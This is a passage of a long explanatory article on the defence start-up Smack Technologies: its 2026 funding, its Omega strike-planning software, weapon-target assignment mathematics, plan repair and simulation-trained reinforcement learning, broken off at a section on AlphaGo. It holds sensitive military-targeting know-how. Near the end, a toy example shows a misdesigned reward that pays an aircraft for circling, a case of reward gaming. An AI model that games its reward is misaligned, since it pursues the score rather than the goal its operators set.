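# Smack Technologies and its $61 million round for battlefield AI

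## The August 2026 funding round, the company, and how strikes are planned

Smack Technologies is an American start-up that builds artificial intelligence for planning military strikes. In August 2026 it raised $61 million from venture-capital firms. Stone reported the round for Reuters on 17 August, and the company announced it the next day in a press release, *Smack Raises $61 Million Series B to Bring Intelligent Autonomy* (2026). Costanoa Ventures and First In led the round. Nine other firms joined them: Bloomberg Beta, Felicis, Fortitude Ventures, Geodesic Capital, Nomi Capital, Palumni VC, Point72 Ventures, Sapphire Ventures and Scribble Ventures. Smack says it has raised over $90 million since its founding.

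Start-ups usually sell shares to investors in stages. A seed round pays for the first work on an idea, a Series A for turning it into a product, and a Series B usually for expansion once the company has some customers. At each stage, the company and its investors agree on a valuation, a price for the whole company, which determines how large a share the new money buys. Smack and its investors kept the valuation private, so outsiders know how much money the company raised, but not how much of the company it bought or whether the valuation had risen since the spring.

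Nine of the eleven firms in the round, including both lead investors, had already invested by March. Only Nomi Capital and Sapphire Ventures were new. Existing investors know a company better than outsiders do, and they take a real risk when they put in more money. But they also have an earlier stake to protect, so a round they lead is weaker evidence of outside enthusiasm than one led by a new investor.

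Smack plans to spend the money on speeding up production of Omega, its planning software for headquarters, and on hardware for Alpha, a display that troops wear on the forearm. It also wants to extend its models to more kinds of military work and to hire researchers and engineers. Stone gave Omega priority, while Terrill (2026), in *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display*, treated the round as money for Alpha. Neither said how the money would be divided between the two products.

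### The company

Andy Markoff and Clint Alanis founded Smack in 2024. Both had served in the Marine Raiders, the Marine Corps' special-operations troops. Markoff, the chief executive, spent ten and a half years in the Marines, half of them in the infantry, and also taught officers how to coordinate air and ground weapons. He left in 2017, worked at the data-software company Palantir, and tried being a mountain guide. He traces the idea for the company to 2016, when he helped run strikes in Iraq and found the process a mess. The company grew out of later talks with Alanis, who was retiring in 2023 after twenty years' service. Alanis told him that the military's way of running strikes had not changed in a decade and would not work against China or Russia. Alanis is now chief operating officer, and Dan Gould is chief technology officer, according to The Next Web's *Smack Technologies raises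 $61m as the Pentagon's hurry becomes a battlefield-AI business* (2026).

Smack Technologies first announced funding on 2 March 2026, a combined $32 million from its seed and Series A rounds. Point72 Ventures led the seed round, and Geodesic Capital and Costanoa led the Series A. The company was then issuing its news from El Segundo, California, but by August it was issuing it from Austin, Texas, where it has an office for the Alpha work.

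Smack had 19 employees in April and 51 in August, and it expects about 85 by the end of the year. Stone links the rapid hiring to the Pentagon's break in March with Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, after which the Marine Corps and the Navy pressed Smack to speed up production. At least three in five of the August staff had been there for less than five months. That matters more at Smack than it might elsewhere, because the company describes its main asset as knowledge it gathers from experienced officers and builds into software.

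Smack calls itself the first "frontier AI lab" for national security. It uses the term differently from the rest of the industry, where it means a lab that trains the largest and most capable general models. Greg Sands, who founded Costanoa, said in the August release that the right model for a military task is more likely to be small and based on physics than large and based on language.

### What planning a strike involves

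"Fires" is the military's word for weapons that hit from a distance, such as artillery, missiles and bombs dropped from aircraft. Fires planning means deciding which targets to strike, with which weapons, in what order and when. It is part of what officers call the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

Markoff's example is Mosul, in northern Iraq, where he was a special operations officer in the task force in 2016. He ran the kill chain for the Iraqi and Kurdish forces who were driving Islamic State from the city. In Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*, an interview from the spring of 2026, he recalled doing this with PowerPoint and the other Microsoft Office programs. His team chose weapons for targets on whiteboards and charted the timetable in a slide deck. They crashed the shared file server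 every morning trying to upload it.

Besides the clumsy software, Markoff had to contend with a shortage of munitions. He told Military Times that the front ran for about a hundred miles, with thousands of possible targets and never enough munitions. A bomb used on one target was not available for the next, so an aircraft might do more good by circling with its weapon unused, in case a more dangerous target appeared, than by striking the one in view. Markoff had to weigh the value of the visible target against the likelihood and value of a later one, and he did the calculation in his head.

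The number of possible strike plans grows quickly with the number of weapons and targets. Ten weapons can be assigned to ten targets in more than 3.6 million ways, before anyone has settled the timing, the routes or which sensor will watch the impact. Experienced planners use rules of thumb to discard most of the options at once. This is fast and usually good enough, but they can't know how much better a discarded plan might have been.

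Mosul was also an easy case in one respect, because Islamic State had no air force. Against China or Russia, Markoff argues, American aircraft could not count on controlling the sky. They would have to open a gap in the defences, strike, and leave before the gap closed, then repeat the process. Planners call each such burst a pulse. He says one pulse may combine sensors, aircraft and supplies from around the world, with individual munitions landing within ten seconds of their scheduled time. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026), he stressed that one task has to happen a set number of seconds before another, which in turn depends on a third.

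Military staffs divide this work by how far ahead they are looking, and Markoff names three horizons:

- The **deliberate** horizon covers the next one to six months. Planners decide what the campaign is trying to achieve and which parts of the enemy's forces to wear down first.
- The **execution** horizon covers the next one to four days. Here they turn the long plan into particular strikes with particular aircraft and munitions.
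- The **dynamic** horizon is the present moment, when a target moves, the weather closes in, or an aircraft with a broken sensor turns for home.

Each horizon limits the next. A missile that seems the obvious choice for today's target may be needed later in the campaign, in three weeks, and the officer handling the target may have no way to see that. Smack first worked on the three horizons separately, with the Marine Corps on the deliberate one, the Air Force on execution and the Navy on the dynamic one. It is now trying to join them in a single workflow.

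Markoff says that a long-range plan can currently take a month to build, and that a plan for the next one to four days takes one to four days. The second figure matters more, because a plan that takes three days to build relies on information that is already three days old when the first aircraft takes off. He says that planning a single pulse takes three to four days, while The Next Web describes the same kind of work as taking hours of staff time. None of these figures is based on a measurement, and the longest come from Markoff, who is selling a product meant to shorten planning.

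The same caution applies to the account of planning on whiteboards. *The Frontier AI Lab for National Security* also describes strike coordination by hand-drawn map and manual sums, but Jake Storm, who wrote it, is a partner at Felicis, which owns part of Smack. Since Mosul, the Pentagon's Project Maven has produced AI tools that turn raw sensor data into lists of targets faster than any analyst could. Planners may still schedule strikes by hand, because that is a different job from finding targets. If software has sped up only the target-finding, planners have a longer queue of targets than before.

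### Options, repairs and intent

A planning staff normally prepares several courses of action for its commander. Each is a complete plan that sets out who does what, where and when, and the commander picks one or sends the staff back to work. Comparing them properly is slow, so a staff short of time prepares fewer.

Events can disrupt a finished plan. If one aircraft in a pulse drops out, another can take its target but might arrive four minutes late, after the three minutes of jamming planned for that area have ended. Plan repair means changing the existing plan to deal with such a failure without starting again. Smack claims that Omega produces options in minutes and repairs plans in seconds.

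Both jobs assume that headquarters can talk to the troops doing the fighting. Markoff told Reuters that the next war will be more decentralised than any the United States has fought, with troops unable to rely on a steady link to an operations centre. Armies have long dealt with this problem through commander's intent, a short statement of the goal and its limits that guides subordinates when they cannot ask for orders. A platoon that knows why it was to hold a bridge can work out what to do if the bridge has already been destroyed. Markoff told Terrill that with Alpha his company is "essentially encoding commander's intent", including a unit's constraints and its obligations to neighbouring units. This is hard because a good subordinate fills in what the commander left out, while software has only what people put into it.

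The company's pitch often refers to large language models and reinforcement learning. A large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a general model trained mainly on text. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model tries a move in a simulation, receives a score based on how good the outcome is, and becomes a little more likely to repeat moves that scored well. Smack uses this method to build domain-specific models, each trained for one kind of task. Markoff says the models have to practice in simulation because there is no record of a third world war for them to study.

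He also told Defense One that commercial language models cannot do the detailed time and distance calculations that a strike needs, or trade one goal off against another. His argument about the missing data is hard to dispute. His claim about calculations and trade-offs is a vendor's judgement of competing products, made in March 2026 without a published test, and it is weak evidence about a language model that can hand the arithmetic to other software.

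### The case for deciding faster, and the case against

Markoff argued in the August release that the next war between equals will go to the side that turns information into action fastest, even if the other side has more sensors and weapons. Smack calls this "decision dominance", a phrase older than the company. Army generals were using it in March 2021, according to Breaking Defense's *Army's New Aim Is 'Decision Dominance'*, and the head of Army Futures Command defined it as sensing, understanding, deciding, acting and assessing "faster and more effectively than any adversary". The reporter, Sydney Freedberg, asked him how this differed from the Future Combat System, an Army programme that had promised much the same and was cancelled in 2009. The general replied that the earlier programme had fixed its requirements before anyone understood the technology, and that this time the Army would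 experiment first.

The phrase goes back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and Air Force colonel who died in 1997. As an instructor, Boyd had a standing bet that he could get behind any opponent in a mock dogfight within forty seconds, and he never lost it. He later expanded his ideas about air combat into a general account of conflict, which the Air Force's press published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018). At its centre is a cycle that soldiers call the OODA loop. A fighter observes what is happening, orients (makes sense of it using training and experience), decides, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle begins again.

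In this account, the advantage of speed compounds. If one side needs an hour to go round the loop and the other needs three, the faster side has changed the situation three times before the slower side acts on what it saw. The slower side's orders no longer fit the situation, and it starts its next loop more confused, so it falls further behind. Boyd called this getting inside the enemy's decision cycle. The idea came to be accepted almost without question in the Marine Corps, Markoff's old service. Boyd taught Marine officers in the Basic Course at Quantico for five years and had a large part in the Corps' adoption of manoeuvre warfare. Markoff also cites the loop, and describes tactics as largely a matter of seeing and shooting first and being seen last.

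White (2026), deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, objects that the race for speed is dismantling the loop that justified it. In his account, software first merges observing and orienting into instant recognition, as when an F-35 fighter combines its sensor feeds into one picture on the pilot's visor. Then it begins to forecast what the enemy will do. Finally, it gives the forecast a confidence score and acts without a human decision once the score passes a preset threshold. White calls the result "predict-act" and compares it to an arrow, which keeps to its original aim instead of using the results of each action to correct the next, as a loop does.

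Some weapons already work this way, White notes, including the Phalanx gun that defends ships and Israel's Iron Dome, because an incoming missile leaves no time for people to deliberate. He worries about using the same logic at higher levels of decision-making. An enemy who understands the software can feed it false signals to provoke a predictable response, and two automated systems can trigger each other. White cites the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped out roughly a trillion dollars in minutes, and asks what the equivalent would look like between nuclear powers. The analogy doesn't show how likely such an event is. Markets had also deliberately connected their algorithms to one another, which rival armies have not done.

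Smack says Omega offers options from which a commander chooses, which keeps the decision step in place. Markoff told Terrill that the aim of Alpha is not to have AI make decisions either. In the August release, though, he said that the Pentagon needs "the entire decision-making process to become more autonomous", with people kept where they add ethical or strategic value and taken out elsewhere. White expects a similar shift, in which commanders move from choosing among options to approving in advance the conditions under which an option runs. Writing intent into software is at least related to that.

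One reader disputed White's account of Boyd in a comment beneath the article, arguing that in Boyd's mature work orientation runs all the time, rather than only as a second step, and determines what a commander notices and recognizes as surprising. On that reading, a merged sensor picture would improve only observation, and a staff that mistook it for understanding would have skipped orientation. Boyd is partly to blame for the confusion. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was using the term by the mid-1970s but still described a plain four-step sequence in 1989, and drew the fuller version only in the 1990s.

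Slowness is also risky. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) write for the National Defense University that a decision has to be quick, rest on accurate information and still fit a situation that has changed. A staff that waits for certainty may miss the moment to act. On that view, plan repair is the most interesting part of Smack's offer because it uses news from the battlefield to update the plan, as a decision loop is meant to do. But a repair that only finds another aircraft for the same target corrects the timetable, and somebody still has to ask whether the target is the right one.

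## Omega: software that plans strikes and repairs the plan

Smack normally reserves its 14-minute video of Omega for generals. After the August round, it shared the video with Military Times, and Markoff explained what the software does at each stage. The video follows a plan for joint fires, which are strikes that draw on several military services, from deliberate planning months ahead to a decision someone has to make immediately.

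A commander uploads intelligence and planning documents to give Omega background on the operation, then selects factors such as units and boundaries. Omega generates high-level plans with detailed workflows beneath them. It offers several options and lists the pros and cons of each. A plan names the targets and puts them in order over a month or two to weaken the enemy's force step by step. Markoff says the result looks like something a human staff would produce, and the staff can adjust it.

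Once the operation starts, the commander follows it live and changes the plan when new information arrives, such as an intelligence report, an inventory list or a weather forecast. The Reuters report on the funding round, published in The Star as *Pentagon pressure drives Smack's funding round*, describes the same function as Omega adapting the plan when munitions, sensors or shooters drop out.

The video compares all this to Amazon's "last-mile" problem of getting each parcel from the depot to the door with the fewest vans and miles. Markoff accepts the comparison but adds that a strike planner has to pair assets with one another as well as schedule them, and do both with the long campaign in mind. The comparison also leaves out the enemy, who can move and shoot back.

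The video is good evidence of what Omega's users would see and do, but poor evidence of whether the plans are any good, because vendors choose what to show in their demonstrations and Smack has already used parts of this one in its marketing.

### What runs underneath

DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) quotes a fuller technical description that Markoff gave by email in October. A commander uses Omega to generate objectives, then tactics to achieve them, then tasks to carry out the tactics, all linked in a single plan. If a task fails, software can use these links to identify the objective the task served and look for another way to achieve it.

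Markoff describes Omega as a suite of small, domain-specific models, with no single large model at its centre. They combine methods "ranging from classical planning algorithms to deep reinforcement learning". A classical planning algorithm uses explicit rules about what each action requires and changes to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Given the same inputs, it returns the same plan, and an officer can trace why it chose a step. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error. Once trained, it can judge a situation quickly, but nobody can tell from its millions of internal numbers why it reached a particular judgment.

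Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. In many hybrid systems, the network generates promising moves, and the classical part checks that they follow the rules and fit together. Markoff did not say how Omega divides the work, so it is unclear how much of a finished plan an officer could trace.

Omega uses large language models from other companies in what Markoff calls limited instances, and Smack ties their answers to its own "context graph". Such a graph is generally a database of things and the relations between them, such as which battalion a battery belongs to or which launcher a missile fits. A language model that has to answer from the graph is less likely to make up equipment that doesn't exist. According to the company, Omega also uses computer vision to interpret images in real time.

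The models are small enough to run on computers at scattered headquarters without a constant link to a distant data centre. Each site works within limits that a higher headquarters has set, solves its own part of the problem when communications fail, and transmits when it can.

Markoff expects enemies to flood the battlefield with false data, so Smack checks new data before any model learns from it. The company uses many small models, so it can retrain one without changing the rest. These measures protect what the models learn, but they do less to protect the day's plan, because a decoy that fools a radar can enter that plan without any model being retrained.

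### The assignment problem

Operations researchers have studied the core of this job since the 1950s under the name of weapon-target assignment. In its missile-defence form, several missiles are on their way, each threatens a site of known value, and the defender has a limited stock of interceptors. The defender wants the assignment with the smallest expected loss:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_j V_j \prod_i (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

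$V_j$ is the value of the site that missile *j* threatens. $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one interceptor of type *i* destroys missile *j*, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of interceptors of that type that the defender fires at it. The product is the probability that the missile survives everything fired at it. Multiplying that probability by the site's value gives the expected loss there, and the sum adds up these losses. The defender can't use more interceptors than it has, and each $x_{ij}$ must be a whole number.

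An attacker can use the same formula. *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) defines $V_j$ as the value of an enemy target, and the attacker tries to minimise the value that survives.

Suppose two missiles threaten sites worth 10 and 6, and the defender has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of stopping a missile. A missile has a 0.3 chance of getting past one interceptor, 0.09 of getting past two and 0.027 of getting past all three.

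| Interceptors on first / second missile | Expected loss, site worth 10 | Expected loss, site worth 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 0.27 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 2 / 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.70 |
| 1 / 2 | 3.00 | 0.54 | 3.54 |
| 0 / 3 | 10.00 | 0.16 | 10.16 |

The best split sends two interceptors at the missile that threatens the more valuable site and one at the other. Putting all three on the first missile more than doubles the expected loss, because each further interceptor reduces the loss by less than the one before it. At the more valuable site, the first interceptor saves 7 points of expected loss, the second 2.1 and the third only 0.63.

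The same arithmetic can help a commander who wants to save ammunition. The expected loss is 16 with no interceptors, 9 with one, 4.8 with two and 2.7 with three. The best choice depends on the situation. A commander who expects another attack that night might accept 4.8 and keep an interceptor in reserve, which is the kind of calculation Markoff did in his head at Mosul. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, handles the choice by adding the cost of each weapon to the formula, or by capping the total cost and solving again for each cap. Under the first method, the defender here should hold back the third interceptor if keeping it is worth more than 2.1, the amount by which using it would reduce the expected loss.

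A person can check four splits on paper. But if the weapons differ, each of *m* weapons can go to any of *n* targets, so there are *n*<sup>*m*</sup> possible assignments. Three different interceptors and two missiles give 8. Ten weapons and ten targets give ten billion. Only 3.6 million of those send exactly one weapon to each target, and the rest double up on some targets and leave others alone. Twenty weapons and twenty targets give about 10<sup>26</sup>.

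Real strikes involve more choices, such as when to launch. If each of those ten weapons can launch at any of six times, ten billion assignments become roughly 600 million billion. Many of the new combinations are impossible, and identifying them takes more work. An aircraft that could hit a target at nine o'clock may not have the fuel to wait until twenty past. A missile that needs a drone to track its target can't be used while that drone is assigned to another strike. The textbook formula doesn't account for time. Norkin addresses a small part of the problem by giving every weapon and target a location, so that the chance of a hit depends on where each one is.

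### Finding a good plan

Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986, as Ahuja and colleagues recount, that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete. The many NP-complete problems can be converted into one another, so a method that solved every case of one quickly would solve all of them quickly. A method counts as quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. But NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and the problem a staff faces on a given morning may be much easier.

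The simplest methods are heuristics, formal versions of the planners' rules of thumb. A natural one is the greedy method, which assigns each weapon in turn wherever it cuts the expected loss most. This works in the missile example. The first interceptor would cut the expected loss by 7 if assigned to the first missile and by 4.2 if assigned to the second, so it goes to the first. The next would cut it by 4.2 on the second missile but only 2.1 on the first, so it goes to the second. The last goes to the first missile.

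With different weapons, the greedy rule can fail badly. Suppose two targets are each worth 10. Weapon A has a 0.9 chance of destroying the first target and a 0.8 chance of destroying the second, while weapon B has chances of 0.8 and 0.1. The greedy rule assigns A to the first target because that gives the largest single gain, which leaves B for the second. The expected surviving value is 10. Swapping the two weapons reduces it to 4. Ahuja and colleagues built a stronger heuristic on this kind of exchange. It starts from a complete plan and searches for chains of trades among many targets at once that would improve the plan.

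Exact solvers guarantee the best answer to the problem as written, and avoid checking every plan by ruling out whole groups. In the missile example, any plan that ignores the second missile loses at least 6. Once the solver has found the 2/1 split, which loses 2.7, it can rule out all those plans without checking them. This method is called branch and bound. Another approach, which Norkin uses, is to rewrite the formula so that ordinary commercial software can solve it. Logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, which leaves a smooth curve that short straight lines can follow as closely as the user likes. Manne published the logarithm step in 1958 and credited it to George Dantzig, a founder of the field.

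Exact solvers have improved greatly since 2003, when Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own exact method handled 80 of each, and their heuristic found nearly optimal plans for 200 of each within seconds. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) solved problems with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. Their solver also solved exactly, in seconds, problems that had previously taken hours. It starts with a small pool of candidate pieces of a plan and adds another only after calculating that it could improve the result.

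*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) still calls exact methods impractical for large real-world allocations. Bertsimas and Paskov have made that judgement outdated for the basic problem, with one volley and fixed numbers. It is better supported for problems with several goals, moving targets and time limits, where researchers still rely heavily on heuristics.

One family of heuristics imitates evolution by repeatedly combining and altering the better plans in a population. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) runs this process on graphics chips, on the reasoning that weapon assignment typically needs an answer within a few seconds. The algorithm tries both to stop more targets and to use fewer weapons, so it can offer a commander a range of trade-offs. On a standard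 mathematical test problem with no military content, it took about 10 seconds to complete a fixed amount of searching, while five rivals on the same kind of chip took between 18 and 651 seconds.

Trained policies do most of their computing in advance. Reinforcement learning may take days of simulated fights, but the trained network then responds almost at once. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) compared a trained policy with a hand-written rule over 500 simulated drone attacks. The policy cut average damage to the defended zones by about 22 per cent and raised the share of available weapons in use from 55 to 63 per cent. These results are encouraging, but the only other baseline was random choice, and a modern solver would be much harder to beat.

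*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) applies a language model to the dynamic version of the problem, in which targets and weapons change as the fight goes on. Storm, one of Smack's investors, says such models were not built for a similar task, allocating ammunition over weeks of operations.

These results make a mixed design like Omega's look sensible, but they also weaken one argument for buying it. If a published method can solve the plain assignment problem on a laptop, a competitor could combine that method with a commercial language model. Smack's advantage, if it has one, must come from what the textbook problem leaves out: timing, fuel, sensors, and the judgement that Smack tries to collect from experienced officers.

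### Repairing the plan

In the earlier example of two missiles and a 2/1 split, the interceptor meant for the second missile could develop a fault before launch. If nobody changes the plan, two interceptors still go after the first missile and none after the second, and the expected loss rises from 2.7 to 6.9. Plan repair means moving one of the two working interceptors to the second missile, which lowers the expected loss to 4.8. With one fewer interceptor, the defender can't get back to 2.7, but the change avoids half of the increase.

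In this small case, the repaired plan is also the best possible plan with two interceptors. In a large operation, a repaired plan can differ from the best fresh one. A fresh plan might score slightly better but give new targets to forty crews already in the air with fuel and weapons for the old ones. Good repair therefore has to account for the disruption caused by changing the plan, which the assignment formula does not. Markoff described the choice to Cerebral Valley in terms of time on target, the moment when a weapon is due to land. When an aircraft turns back with a broken sensor, the planner ideally fills the gap without changing that time. If the time has to change, somebody must work out how the delay affects every other aircraft and missile on its way.

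News from the battlefield can also improve a plan that has not failed. If the defender has time to see the results of its first shots, it can fire one interceptor at each missile and then fire the third at any survivor, or at the more dangerous missile if both survive. This cuts the expected loss from 2.7 to about 1.8 with the same three interceptors, because the defender doesn't waste a second shot on a missile it has already destroyed.

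*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this process over many rounds. The paper, from the Naval Postgraduate School and the University of California, Berkeley, is the closest published research to what Smack means by repair. In each round, a commander divides a fixed number of interceptors among the surviving threats, some of which are harder to hit than others. The commander learns which threats are gone only when the round ends.

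The researchers expected full optimisation over all future rounds to be too slow for real use, so they tested simple rules based only on what is left. The simplest rule spreads the interceptors evenly, regardless of differences in difficulty. It is optimal when all the threats are equally hard or when the commander has just two shots per round. If the number of interceptors grows in step with the number of threats, the even rule takes at most a fixed number of extra rounds to clear the attack, however large it is. Greedy rules that account for difficulty came close to the optimum in the numerical tests.

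The best way to assign shots depends on the commander's goal. Chen and colleagues compared three goals, which were clearing the attack as fast as possible, clearing all of it before a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible. One greedy rule suits the first two and another suits the third. The even rule does best on speed and worst on the deadline. With two threats and a distant deadline, it is best to start by concentrating fire on the harder threat, which a commander who likes early successes might resist.

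So fast repair does not in itself require deep learning. If the job is to divide the remaining interceptors after each round, a short rule may do nearly as well as any other method. But the model is much simpler than a strike by dozens of aircraft. All its threats matter equally, the supply of shots does not shrink from one round to the next, and there is no refueling.

Repair is harder still when the units can't all talk to one another. Mammadov and colleagues designed a method in which each unit knows only its own weapons and the list of targets. Each unit calculates how much the expected loss would fall if it sent one of its weapons at a given target, then sends its best option as a bid to its neighbours, which relay it. When bids clash, the better one wins. The units can accept all the bids that don't clash in the same round, because the gains from those bids add together. Fewer rounds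 mean fewer radio messages, which an enemy can use to find the sender. In simulations, the method produced better plans with less communication than two earlier methods. Markoff's description of sites that solve locally and report when they can suggests that Omega faces the same problem, though he has not said what it does when two sites that were out of contact have both claimed the same target.

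### When the numbers are guesses

A solver finds the best plan for the numbers it is given. In the missile example, somebody had to decide that one site was worth 10 and the other 6, and that an interceptor works seven times in ten.

Even if the second figure is wrong, the 2/1 split remains the best choice as long as each interceptor has a better than 23 per cent chance of success. The error affects the forecast much more. If the true figure is 0.5 instead of 0.7, the expected loss is 5.5, about twice what the software predicted. The commander would have the right plan but badly overestimate its safety, which could affect a later decision, such as whether to evacuate. Any error in the figure is probably an overestimate. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, cites the naval writer Wayne Hughes, who found that navies consistently overrate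 their weapons before using them in war.

Errors in the values are worse, because they change the plan. If the second site is really worth 11, the defender should have sent two interceptors at the second missile and one at the first. Tests on a range can't measure the value of a power station or an airfield, because it depends on what the commander is trying to do, and sensible officers will disagree about it.

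The formula also assumes that interceptors fail independently. If they all share a flaw, so that enemy jamming defeats every one of them or none, a second interceptor on the same missile adds nothing. The 2/1 split then has an expected loss of 4.8 instead of 2.7. The 1/2 split has the same expected loss, so choosing between them makes no difference.

Minimising the average loss is only one possible goal. Norkin points out that some targets must be hit with near certainty, and adds a limit on the chance that each one survives. If the defender insists that the first missile have no more than a 5 per cent chance of getting through, all three interceptors must go to it, and the expected loss rises to 6.27. That may be right if the first site is a hospital. If the defender only wants the best chance of stopping both missiles, the 2/1 and 1/2 splits are equally good, at just under 64 per cent.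 Software that presents one plan as "best" relies on a choice between such goals, and the pros and cons that Omega lists are useful to a commander only if they show that choice.

Mammadov and colleagues write that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage, but their formula counts only the value of the surviving targets and the cost of the weapons. Harm to civilians counts only if somebody adds it, as a penalty or as a list of forbidden strikes. The formula also leaves out the enemy's response. An opponent who knows that the defender always protects the most valuable site first can send cheap decoys there and aim the real missile at another site.

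Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, sees this as a return to a mistake from the Vietnam War. Captured ground meant little there, so the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and even an accurate count could not have measured the Viet Cong's will to keep fighting. A later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count a good measure of success. Planning software could repeat the mistake faster, because a model scored on targets destroyed will favour plans that destroy many targets, whether or not they bring the end of the war closer.

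Gallitelli wants staffs to keep using numbers. He cites Christopher Lawrence's database of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991, in which force ratios and rates of advance helped explain who won. He objects to treating the output as a prediction. A staff can guard against that by rerunning the plan with different guesses. The commander can rely on a recommendation that holds over a wide range, as the 2/1 split does for the interceptor's success rate. If the recommendation flips when one value moves from 10 to 12, the commander should know that it depends on a human judgement about that value.

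### How fast Omega is

Smack's public claims about speed changed during 2026. In its March release, the company said its products enabled "campaign-informed planning in seconds" on every horizon, from six months ahead to the present. In the spring interview with Cerebral Valley, Markoff described a goal of cutting the time to plan a pulse of strikes from days to "minutes to seconds". By August, Smack was promising campaign planning in minutes and plan updates in seconds. In October, Markoff repeated to DefenseScoop that commanders can repair a plan in seconds, but gave no figure for making one.

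The August claim is more modest than the one in March, and easier to believe. Smack may have learned how long the software takes with real users' data, or it may simply have worded the claim more carefully. A staff that now needs three days to plan a pulse would hardly notice whether the software took forty seconds or four minutes, but seconds do matter when the software has to repair a plan while the aircraft are already flying.

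Neither release gives the size of the problem, the computer used or the quality of the plan, and without those, a planning time means little. Bertsimas and Paskov give the number of weapons and targets and the kind of machine with their figures. "Minutes" for Omega could mean twenty strikes or two thousand. The clock could start when an officer uploads the documents, or only after the staff has corrected what Omega took from them. The figure almost certainly leaves out the time people need to read the options and approve one, which could be much longer than the time the software takes.

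No public independent test of Omega has turned up. A useful test would give Omega and a human staff the same scenario, time both from the first document to the approved plan, and have judges score the plans without knowing who made them. Where a solver can find the optimal assignments, testers could also measure how far Omega's fall short. They could then remove an aircraft halfway through and have the judges score the repaired plan.

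## How the models are trained in simulated wars

Omega's models have to learn what the assignment formula leaves out, such as why a pilot would avoid the route that looks shortest on a map. Smack trains them in a simulated war, and Markoff told Cerebral Valley that this environment is the company's real advantage. He told Terrill that Smack began with software for headquarters because it could train that AI around day-to-day operations.

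### From interviews to simulated wars

Smack first decides how much of a war to simulate. Markoff says nobody could compute an environment covering every possible action in a world war, so the company starts with the problem a contract requires it to solve.

Staff then interview officers who know that problem, using a tool Smack built for these interviews. Some answers become constraints on what can happen in the simulation. For example, a rule might keep tanker aircraft out of range of enemy missiles. Other answers shape the personality of a simulated character, which looks up the relevant interview material before acting. Markoff calls this RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), a technique normally used with large language models, so Smack probably uses such models to play some of the people in its simulated wars.

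The team adds the physics, such as how aircraft fly and what sensors can detect, and drafts how the fight could unfold. Markoff calls the result a seed scenario and compares it to a film about a third world war. Experts go through it step by step, mark what would never happen and explain why. The team corrects the scenario and shows it to them again. Once the experts accept it, Smack generates thousands of variations and trains the models on them by reinforcement learning. *Why We Invested In SMACK* says thousands of AI agents are in training, though Gaspar-Asaoka and Gillespie wrote it for Geodesic Capital, which owns part of the company.

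A model in training acts inside the scenario, and its actions change what happens next, so the film comparison fits the experts better than the models.

### One bomb and two targets

In *Defense startup’s AI aims to make every munition count*, Terrill (2026) recounts Markoff's problem of rationing bombs at Mosul. A much smaller version of that problem shows how the training works.

An aircraft has one bomb and an hour of fuel. Its crew can see a truck worth 4 points, which will be gone within the hour. A missile launcher worth 10 points has a 50 per cent chance of appearing by then. The crew can bomb the truck or wait.

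In the language of reinforcement learning, the **state** is the situation at the moment of choice: one bomb, an hour of fuel and a truck in view. The possible **actions** are to strike or to wait. The **reward** is the points for whatever the aircraft hits. A **policy** is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One run from take-off to landing is an episode, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

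$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward that arrives *k* steps after time *t*, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If one step is an hour and $\gamma$ is 0.9, striking the truck is worth 4 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10, or 4.5, so the best policy is to wait.

The model is not given the 50 per cent chance, and it starts by choosing at random. Over thousands of episodes, waiting earns slightly more reward than striking, and each update makes the model a little more likely to wait. A real operation has far too many states for a model to try each one, so a neural network learns to estimate the value of new states from those it has already encountered.

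Even in this example, training can produce a bad policy. If launchers in reality appear only 30 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 2.7 points, and a policy trained in the faulty simulation will make the wrong choice every time. The scoring can also reward the wrong behaviour. A designer who wants patient crews might add a tenth of a point for every minute the aircraft circles with its bomb. An hour of circling then earns up to 6 points, more than the truck is worth, even if no launcher appears.

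### What Go had and war lacks

The best-known success of this kind of training is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. Professional commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. A publication from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, describes a military "Move 37" as the ultimate prize for software that helps commanders make decisions.

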